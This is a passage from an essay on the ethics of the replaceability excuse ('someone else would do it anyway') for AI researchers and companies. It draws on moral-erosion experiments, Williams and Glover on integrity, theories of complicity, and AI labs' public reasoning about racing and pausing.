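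The researchers found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3 per cent did. When the groups learned that somebody had cancelled the donation and then chose again, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone.

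In another version, the eight people chose in turn, knowing what the earlier ones had done. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95 per cent of those who followed took the money. Only two of the 30 groups gave anything.

It is less clear what happens when people can use the replacement claim itself as an excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people justify selfish acts by saying that someone else would do the same. They concluded that their results were consistent with a clear moral norm limiting the effect of this excuse. An earlier version (2017) was more definite, reporting that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no norm and somebody else could step in. If that is right, the excuse should be especially tempting in AI, where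 people disagree about whether speeding it up is wrong.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm against harmful trades gave little protection when traders were easily replaced. In their experiment, people made money from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In two of the markets, a trader who held back could reduce total trade, and 16 per cent of people in one and 32 per cent in the other attempted trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. In a third market, any one trader could supply everyone, so others could immediately replace a trader who held back. There, 83 per cent attempted such trades, although people considered trading about as inappropriate as in the other markets.

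Mentioning the excuse may itself change what people do. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,414 Germans to choose between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. A random fifth had one of their choices carried out, as either a cash payment or a donation to reduce emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. Preliminary results suggest that this kind of statement led to more selfish choices, especially for travel and clothing. Telling people that the seat might otherwise stay empty had a larger effect.

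None of this proves that the excuse is bad. Someone who accepts premise 1 can say that the people who took €10 in Falk's groups did almost nothing wrong, because they had almost no chance of saving the mice, while someone who rejects it will think they gave in to temptation. The vaccine traders acted against their own standards, but those standards could be mistaken. The experiments also gave people less influence than most AI researchers have. One selfish person could undo the restraint of seven others, whereas a researcher who refuses to work on AI usually slows it a little, even if nobody else refuses.

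The results give researchers a reason to distrust their own judgment of the argument. If €10 and a sentence about someone else taking the flight can change what people choose, a large salary probably affects how convincing an engineer finds the same argument.

### Promising to stop if others do

Many people would rather not decide alone. Ziegler and colleagues mention a large experiment with non-student participants in which traders preferred to make their decisions depend on what others did. An engineer could do the same by promising to stop if enough colleagues do.

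Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people have a duty to contribute to a joint effort only if it has a good enough chance of success, and that a lower chance is enough when more is at stake. If a crowd has searched a shopping centre for an hour without finding a child's teddy bear, everyone may go home, but if they are looking for the child, they should keep searching even if the chance of success is the same. Hindriks adds that when too few people are willing to help, a person may have a duty to recruit others. So an engineer might have no duty to resign alone but still have a duty to find out who else would resign.

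A pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it would deal with some of the earlier problems. In the example with 200 substitutes, the first 200 researchers to refuse would give up their jobs without slowing AI. If they signed a pledge that took effect at 1,000 signatures, nobody would leave until leaving together would delay AI by nine days a year. People can also use a pledge to show others that they are willing to act. If Ann promises to produce cleanly as soon as Ben does, Ben knows that he can save the fishing community by producing cleanly himself.

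The threshold can be set too high or too low. A promise to stop if everybody else does has no practical effect, because everybody else won't stop. With a low threshold, people would have to leave while companies could still replace them. Signatories might also break their promise on the day it takes effect. Companies that had just lost hundreds of people would offer more money to those who stayed, and each signatory could again calculate that one person's work makes only 16 minutes' difference. An employer might also punish people for signing, though a trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had signed.

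AI workers have shown that they can make a joint threat. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. But the employees wanted their work to continue under Altman, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked much less than people who promise to give up AI research.

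Public protests by AI workers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly taken other forms. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to stop working in the meantime. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, didn't make leaving conditional on what colleagues did. Carlsmith has said he hopes to admit his mistake and leave if he decides that joining was wrong, but that depends on his own judgement, not on how many others would leave with him. None of these three statements shows how many people would stop if others did.

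## Whether an act can be wrong if it changes nothing

Suppose an engineer knows that if they turn down a job, another candidate will do exactly the same work at the same time. AI will arrive on the same day either way. According to premise 1, an act counts against a person only so far as it makes the outcome worse, so the engineer has no reason to refuse. Anyone who still objects has to find something wrong with the work other than its effect on the outcome.

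### George and the weapons laboratory

Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973) pairs a defence of the theory by J. J. C. Smart with an attack by Bernard Williams. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster.

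George's refusal would therefore speed up research that he wants nobody to do. A utilitarian will think it obvious that he should take the job, but Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

In his other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one villager himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all 20. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

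Williams uses the term "negative responsibility" for the utilitarian view that people are responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as well as for what they do. He thinks this view ignores that Pedro makes his own decision. Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Williams thinks people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for other people's.

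Williams connects this with integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a cause, a career or another person, and George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one of these. As a utilitarian, George would have to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many, and give it up whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would increase overall satisfaction. He would then have to become a weapons researcher just because a rival was enthusiastic about weapons. Williams thinks it is absurd to demand this, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

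Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot, so he doesn't hold that integrity always comes first. He offers some questions that might help separate Jim's case from George's, but no rule. One is how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their dying. Another is whether it matters that the people at risk are in front of Jim rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else.

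An AI engineer is more like George than Jim in this respect, since most of the people at risk are far away and nobody knows whether the harm will happen. But Williams's argument applies only to people with a deep commitment against the work. An engineer who would mildly prefer AI to arrive later has no such commitment to give up. Some engineers have built their lives around making these systems, and for them, refusing the job could also mean giving up a commitment.

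### The Solzhenitsyn principle

Glover discussed Williams's argument two years later under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle". The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that an ordinary, courageous person refuses to take part in lies. The lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me", in the translation quoted by The Gospel Coalition. George could likewise say that chemical weapons may come into the world, but not through him.

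Glover objected that someone who refuses on these grounds may have a possessive attitude towards their own virtue. If 20 villagers die because Jim wants to stay innocent, he seems to care more about his innocence than about the villagers.

In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976), Williams replied that this criticism applies only to people with a particular motive. He compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. George would be self-indulgent if he refused because he enjoys seeing himself as a man of principle, but not if he refused because of what the weapons do to people. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, for example if they abandon someone who depends on them so that they can feel impartial. Williams admits that it is hard to identify someone's motive, even one's own.

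That seems a good answer to the accusation of vanity, but it doesn't show that refusing is right. Even if Jim refuses out of sincere horror at killing, 19 people die who could have lived.

Glover also replied, more practically, that we should count all the consequences. Even if somebody else would do the same weapons research, taking the job may have other effects. The scientist could have looked for more useful work, while the other candidate may not care whether their work is useful. Taking the job slightly raises the standing of weapons research among the scientist's colleagues, and turning it down on principle slightly lowers it. A scientist who refuses can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.

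Glover thought the job might damage the scientist as well. Someone who takes it intending to work as slowly as possible has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Even a scientist who is convinced by the reasoning may feel disgusted with himself, much as an atheist with a religious upbringing can feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. Glover took this seriously because he thought people generally need self-respect to behave morally.

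Williams had already questioned such replies. He argued that if taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to regard George's guilt as irrational, and it would be odd for irrational guilt to decide the question. He also thought George was too obscure to influence anyone by example. More generally, he suspected utilitarians of accepting flimsy claims about side effects when these lead to the respectable answer.

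The objection about guilt doesn't fully answer Glover, because a feeling can be irrational and still make someone behave worse. But Glover agreed that side effects won't always justify refusing the job. If the scientist has little influence, a large family and almost no chance of finding other work, the side effects may favour taking it. George's situation is close to this. An unknown engineer whose refusal nobody would notice is in a similar position, though most AI engineers can find other work more easily than George.

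### The petrochemical engineer

MacAskill thinks it can be better to take a morally controversial job than a harmless one. He calls a career morally controversial if there is typically a strong reason against it apart from its consequences, and he includes the arms industry and some kinds of financial trading. His main example is Sophie, the graduate from his argument about charity work, who is now considering a well-paid engineering job at a petrochemical company. The company adds to climate change, but she would give much of her salary to charity.

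If Sophie turns the job down, someone else will take it and the company will probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. Accepting it therefore makes nobody affected by climate change worse off, and it makes the people her donations help better off. If she can quietly reduce emissions, everyone gains a little. MacAskill thinks that if the world's poorest people understood the situation and were asked what she should do, every one of them would tell her to take the job.

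A financial trader is a harder case because a different trader would make different trades and harm different people. Some people are worse off because Sophie took the job, even if the total harm is the same. MacAskill thinks this can still be acceptable if the harm is a side effect that she foresees but doesn't intend. He compares a trader who does less harm than her replacement would have to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If Sophie does as much harm as her replacement or more, the good her donations do has to greatly outweigh the harm she causes.

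MacAskill also answers the objection about integrity. He accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but points out that many people have no deep commitment against oil or finance. A climate campaigner may have one, but he thinks it could rest on a mistake. If she really cares about protecting people from climate change, and could do that best by earning a petrochemical salary and giving it away, her hostility to the industry is misplaced. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who spent years doing work he hated in a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

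Williams could reply that this turns a commitment into a means of producing a result, which is what he objected to. But Engels chose the arrangement himself because he cared so much about communism. It is much less clear that a campaigner who can't bear the thought of working for an oil company has misunderstood her own values.

MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army during the Second World War. He used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Almost everyone admires him, so working for an immoral organisation can't always be wrong.

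The examples of Schindler and Engels give little support to the engineer who changes nothing, however, because both men made a great difference by taking the work. An engineer who works as hard as the next candidate would have, and spends the salary on a nicer house, makes no such difference. If that engineer's choice is acceptable, it must be for some other reason.

### The replaceable servant of a brutal regime

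In an online discussion of MacAskill's argument, a Hungarian commenter pointed out that if it works for investment bankers, it also works for the henchmen of an oppressive regime. Many Hungarians had used it to explain why they cooperated with the communist secret service, and people there now agree that they shouldn't have. The commenter suspected that those who cooperated had misjudged how replaceable they were, because in the 1980s more and more people refused and suffered less and less for it. Another participant added that people who refuse aren't fully replaced, so refusing does weaken the regime somewhat.

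These are good reasons to doubt that the informers were fully replaceable. But suppose one of them was, and the replacement would have written the same reports about the same neighbours. Most people would still think the informer did something wrong.

MacAskill avoids this conclusion by excluding what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men, child traffickers and concentration camp guards. He thinks a morally sensitive person is extremely unlikely to be able to do such work, and that anyone who did it for charity would find it harder to persuade others to give and could disgrace the whole idea. He also thinks the reasons against these careers that don't depend on consequences are much stronger.

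The first two reasons are weak, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* argues. People who think of themselves as good can do horrendous things. The drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres. Reputation is also a poor guide. Many people despised bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, and drug dealers are heroes in parts of Mexico and Colombia. The post concludes that replaceability by itself sets no limit on how much harm a person is allowed to do.

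In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a clearer distinction. He argued that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, and that being replaceable doesn't excuse those acts. Bankers who obey the law may sometimes cause harm indirectly, but that harm may be attributable more to the financial system than to any one of them. The post's author replied that some cases would still be unclear. If ten hit men each give a victim a dose of poison that is harmless alone, and the ten doses together kill him, all ten have done something reprehensible.

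Chappell's distinction is more principled than MacAskill's practical reasons, but it has a drawback. A hit man might kill someone whom another hit man would otherwise have killed at the same moment, then save 19 strangers by donating his fee. By the test MacAskill applies to Sophie, nobody is worse off and 19 people are better off. The numbers are the same as in Jim's case, but each of the 20 villagers gains a good chance of surviving if Jim accepts, and they beg him to do it. The hit man's victim gains nothing from the arrangement and hasn't agreed to it.

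Anyone who thinks the hit man acts wrongly has therefore given up premise 1 as a general rule. They can still apply it to work that violates nobody's rights, but then they have to decide whether AI engineering is that kind of work. Writing code for a language model is very different from shooting someone. But if a company is exposing billions of people to a serious risk of death without their consent, it isn't absurd to think that it violates their rights and that its engineers are helping it do so.

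### What makes someone complicit

The informer and the engineer both help someone else act. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, which one bears for contributing to it or taking part in it. The philosopher Corey Katz compares two accounts of complicity in an article about shoppers (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2023).

Christopher Kutz thinks people act together when they have roughly the same goal and each voluntarily does something intended to contribute to it. The crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War are one example. The raid might have been just as destructive with one crew fewer, but Kutz holds that everyone who took part shares responsibility for the result. He includes even someone who strongly opposed the bombing and took part only to avoid a dishonourable discharge.

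Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think a person has to make a causal contribution to be complicit. On their account, people are responsible for complicity if they voluntarily help to cause someone else's wrongdoing and know, or should know, that it is wrong and that they are contributing to it.

A person can contribute to a harm even if their help wasn't needed. If Suzy and Billy both hit a window with rocks, and either rock would have been enough to break it, they both helped to break it. Katz argues that when 10,000 strangers all hit a man with rocks, and ten would have killed him, each of them helped to kill him, and that such a contribution is enough for complicity.

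One way to identify such a contribution is to look for a group of causes just large enough to produce the result. If a proposal needs three votes and gets four, no single vote was necessary. But each vote belongs to a group of three that was enough to pass the proposal and would not have been enough without it. By this test, all four votes helped to cause the result.

The engineer's contribution is easier to identify because this is a case of pre-emption. The finished model contains the engineer's code and not the other candidate's.

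It is harder to explain why a contribution that changes nothing gives someone a reason to stop. Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, discusses Charles, who drives an old gas guzzler for fun and says climate change will happen whether he drives or not. If that means his driving isn't one of its causes, every other driver can say the same, and climate change has no causes at all. She therefore divides all the activity that causes climate change into groups, each just large enough to cause it, so that Charles's driving is a necessary part of one of them.

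Tiefensee admits that this isn't enough, because the other groups would still cause climate change if Charles stopped. She answers that there is something morally arbitrary about such cases, so the fact that his driving makes no difference shouldn't settle whether he has a reason to give it up. A defender of premise 1 can reply that even if such cases are arbitrary, nobody is better off if he stays at home.

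Even if complicity is wrong, it may not be very wrong. Lepora and Goodin judge how wrong it is by multiplying how bad the main wrong is by how much the person contributed. Katz imagines Carla, who is thinking of buying a slave-made dress from a retailer so large that her purchase won't affect its plans. He thinks she should buy an equally nice, ethically made dress if she can get one for the same price. If it costs three times as much and her family is short of money, he thinks buying the slave-made dress may be acceptable. He is less sure about a customer who could reasonably afford the ethically made one. He suggests that knowingly contributing when it would be easy not to may show disrespect for the victims, but he regards this as a kind of offence, not a clear moral wrong.

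### An engineer who hopes it goes well

An engineer at an AI company is more deeply involved than a shopper. Katz doubts that Carla is part of a joint project with the retailer, because she only wants a dress. But the retailer's employees share its aim of selling goods at a profit, and on Kutz's account they all bear some responsibility for the harm they could have foreseen. The staff of an AI company similarly share the aim of building more capable models.

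Many of them also hope that AI will cure diseases and that nobody will get hurt. On Kutz's account, this hope doesn't excuse them, since a person who hates what a group is doing can still take part in it. But if they share responsibility for a disaster, they presumably also share credit for any cures.

Lepora and Goodin's account depends on whether the company is doing something wrong. No AI company is trying to kill people, so the most likely accusation is recklessness. An engineer who thinks the company is building dangerous systems faster than anyone can make them safe already believes the work is reckless, even if they hope for the best. A colleague who has looked into the risks and reasonably concluded that the company is being careful has a better defence. The engineers with the most doubts therefore have the least excuse for staying, though a colleague who avoids thinking about the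 risks can't easily plead ignorance, because they should have known.

The multiplication that makes Carla's contribution small gives a large number here. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is 80 million expected deaths, and 10,000 people contribute equally. Each person's share is 8,000 expected deaths, even if all of them are fully replaceable. This figure measures each person's responsibility rather than the number of lives they would save by leaving, which could be zero.

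Both accounts could also apply to someone who joins an AI company to make its models safer. In one of Katz's examples, an agency gives a government money for the arts while the government carries out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. Katz thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because its money makes the government look more legitimate. A safety team could also make a reckless company look more legitimate. But Lepora and Goodin accept that being complicit is sometimes the right choice overall, and a safety researcher who greatly reduces the danger has a much better case for taking part than the arts agency does.

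### Rotblat and Hinton

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. He left late that year after learning that Germany had given up its project. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

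Rotblat's departure probably didn't delay the bomb by a day, so if premise 1 is true, the bombing of Japan gave him no reason to leave. Kutz's account fits his decision better, because Rotblat no longer shared the project's goal. He had agreed to help deter Germany, which was no longer necessary, and he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

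He later worked in medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Glover had effects of this kind in mind, and leaving the project must have given Rotblat some extra authority. But other Manhattan Project scientists who stayed until the end of the war also campaigned against nuclear weapons, so he might have achieved much of this without leaving.

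Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite choice for most of his career. His research on neural networks helped make today's AI models possible. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This is at least partly true, because several people independently worked out backpropagation, the training method he helped popularize. But he called it an excuse, which suggests he wasn't entirely satisfied with it.

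Hinton gave a different defence in October 2024, after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He distinguished guilt over doing something you knew you shouldn't have done from regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances, even though it may turn out badly. He said he felt the second.

That defence depends on what Hinton knew at the time, not on whether someone else would have replaced him. He has said he used to think AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. On Lepora and Goodin's account, people aren't responsible for contributing to a wrong they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. This is a better excuse than the normal one, but someone who joins an AI company today after hearing Hinton's warnings can't use it.

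### A firm rule instead of a calculation

A utilitarian may be unpersuaded by arguments about integrity and complicity and still think people should refuse such jobs. Even if the right act is always the one with the best results, people who try to work out the consequences of each act may produce worse results than people who follow a simple rule.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* takes roughly this position. In the vast majority of cases, it advises against taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm and somebody else would take the job anyway. Taking such a job can damage a person's reputation and character, and can make the work more acceptable to others who won't try to do good with it. People are also likely to overestimate the benefits, because an option that looks unusually good is often one they have misjudged.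 80,000 Hours recommends special caution when a person stands to gain money, status or influence, all of which a job at a leading AI company can bring.

Suppose 100 engineers each conclude that they are fully replaceable. Each one who is right does one unit of good by taking the job and donating part of the salary, while each one who is wrong does ten units of net harm. If 80 are right, the group does 80 units of good and 200 of harm, so they would have done better to follow a rule against taking the job. The rule is better unless at least 91 are right. Few engineers could be that sure of their own judgement, given how little applicants know about their competitors and how strongly they may want the job.

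Smart thought it irrational to obey a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good, and he called such obedience "rule worship". His criticism applies when someone knows that breaking the rule is better. In the example, all 100 engineers think they know this, but 20 of them are mistaken.

But a firm rule would have stopped Schindler, and it could keep a good safety researcher away from the company that most needs one. 80,000 Hours therefore allows exceptions, as a rough guide, when the benefits are about 100 times greater than the harms, or between 10 and 1,000 times depending on a person's moral views. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. An engineer could still inflate an estimate of the benefits past these thresholds, although a factor of 100 is much harder to reach than a factor of one.

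Someone also has to decide which jobs the rule covers. 80,000 Hours guesses that it may cover weapons development and factory farming, but leaves leading AI companies to a separate analysis. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* discusses whether the work is legal, a test that is much easier to apply. That test would exclude contract killing but almost no jobs at an AI company. An engineer who wants to follow the stricter rule has to judge whether AI work is seriously harmful, and a large salary can bias that judgement too.

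The rule also doesn't explain why it would be wrong for the engineer described at the start of this section to take the job. The rule is useful because people misjudge their situation, but this engineer knows for certain that the replacement would do exactly the same work. Williams complained that arguments like this try to find a consequentialist basis for feelings that have nothing to do with consequences. A strict utilitarian will answer that a perfectly informed and perfectly replaceable engineer may take the job, and that hardly anyone is in that position.

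Glover considered what would happen if people generally believed this answer. Pomona College explains that they would use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour, so a consequentialist might prefer to keep it secret from most people. In AI it is already widely known, and people openly tell worried engineers that somebody else will do the work. A more practical safeguard is to ask someone who gains nothing from the decision. 80,000 Hours recommends getting an outside view before joining a harmful industry to improve it. An engineer could ask a friend outside AI whether the argument that they are replaceable would sound as convincing if the job paid half as much.

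## When companies say a rival would build it

An engineer at a large AI company can argue that 16 minutes of acceleration a year is too little to matter, but the company can't. Suppose it employs a quarter of the 10,000 researchers in the *L*ᵃ model, with *a* = 0.3. If all 2,500 stopped work for a year, the field would lose about 30 days of progress. If a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, a 30-day delay would save about 6.6 million expected lives. This estimate doesn't include the effects of the company's chips, or of the investors and imitators its products attract.

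A frontier AI company therefore has to rely on the replacement claim. Its leaders usually add that the rival who would take its place is worse. That would give the company a reason to build AI, not just an excuse, because keeping out a more reckless company makes the world safer, whereas a perfectly replaceable engineer makes no difference.

Whether the argument works depends on how much the company speeds up AI, how likely it is to be first, and how much safer its AI would be than a rival's. Suppose the company's existence brings advanced AI forward by two years, which raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Suppose also that it has a one-in-three chance of building advanced AI first, and that otherwise the risk depends only on who is first. To break even, the company's AI has to be six points less likely to cause a catastrophe than a rival's, because 1/3 × 6 = 2. If the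 company brings AI forward by only three months, and the added risk shrinks in proportion, a gap of 0.75 points is enough.

### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

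Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff get startup-like pay if the project worked. He also promised to support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI launched that December.

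Altman's argument starts from the claim that AI will arrive eventually, but his plan was to build it before Google did. If the plan succeeded and didn't slow Google down, AI would arrive sooner than it would have without OpenAI. Altman also doesn't explain in the email why Google would be worse.

Two years later the founders were worried about one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. But they thought the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let him become a dictator. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

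Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk then founded his own AI company, xAI. Anyone who distrusts the existing companies can use Altman's argument to justify starting another, and later founders can use it again if they distrust that one.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have given the fullest public defence of building frontier models despite fearing them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that declining to build it either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic's founders thought they could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist.

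That is a claim about counterfactual impact, and it uses the right baseline. Amodei expects most of the benefit to come through other companies, in what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its reputation for responsible practices attracts staff whom rivals also want. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

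There is some outside evidence of this influence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced in 2023 have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, though lawmakers might otherwise have found another model to follow.

Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. The strategy works better for the company in front, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of Anthropic, so readers can't check whether the benefits outweigh the acceleration.

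Replacement is only part of Amodei's argument. He also thinks stopping AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this was possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

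### Pausing while rivals continue

Anthropic once promised to pause under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

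In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development from version 3.0 of its safety policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

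The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still addresses competition. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

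A rule like this excuses the second company that builds something dangerous, but not the first. In practice the difference may be small, since the median lead at the frontier has lasted about seven weeks. If a company reaches a dangerous level first and waits two months, a rival will often have reached it too, and the rule will then excuse the company that waited. A second equally capable model may add little to the risk that criminals will misuse one, but a second company does add to the danger that companies hurry to build the next model.

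Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has said he would stop development if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of being inclined to. If he couldn't tell whether it was dangerous, he would ask what announcing a pause would achieve. Other companies and governments might take the announcement seriously and act, or they might laugh and carry on. So in the uncertain cases, which are presumably the most common, his decision would depend on a guess about how others would react.

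Some of those reactions can be estimated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the common belief that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would continue at about the same speed and eventually overtake them. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods others have already tested, and buy similar training materials more cheaply.

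If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of the benefit of following them. Suppose American companies each kept a new model private for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. On these estimates, Chinese companies would replace only part of the progress that American companies gave up.

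The two leading American companies have also started to hold back without an agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

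The six-week delay is about 3,800 times as long as the 16 minutes of progress an ordinary researcher adds in a year, although the field loses less than six weeks if rivals and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. The delay shows that a company can tolerate a short wait while others continue. It is weak evidence about whether a company could wait a year, because six weeks is shorter than the typical lead.

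### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. At the time, he published his reasons for working at a company whose technology he thinks could destroy humanity's future.

Much of what he wrote could support an argument against the company. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. As he sees it, the current plan is either to get lucky or to have less advanced AI solve the problem in a hurry. He doesn't think cures and economic growth currently justify the risk, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. In his view, only the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence anyway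 could justify trying to build it. He adds that people can misuse this justification, for example when they mainly want to be involved.

It follows that if everyone else stopped, Anthropic would have no justification for building superintelligence until people understood far better how to do it safely. Carlsmith accepts this and supports a global agreement to hold back. He thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to go ahead on present knowledge. But he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down by itself now. He can imagine a time when it should leave the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away.

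He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. AI companies are unusually well placed to study frontier models, show the public when those models behave alarmingly, set good industry norms and argue for regulation, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than others would. He weighs this against its contribution to the race, to the speed of AI and to dangerous kinds of development. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns that this comparison can mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing other work, and some of them might do more good if spread across governments, nonprofits and other companies. He is also wary of expecting Anthropic to do the right thing when that would require a large sacrifice.

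But whether Anthropic is good overall doesn't decide the matter for him. He thinks that, as a first approximation, an employee helps an organisation go further in the direction it is already going. Someone who joins a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm, unless their own work does enough good to outweigh it. Suppose a company with 5,300 employees raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Divided equally, that is about 0.0002 points per employee. A safety researcher whose own work reduces the risk by 0.001 points does about five times as much good as their share of the harm, but an accountant whose work does nothing to reduce the risk does net harm.

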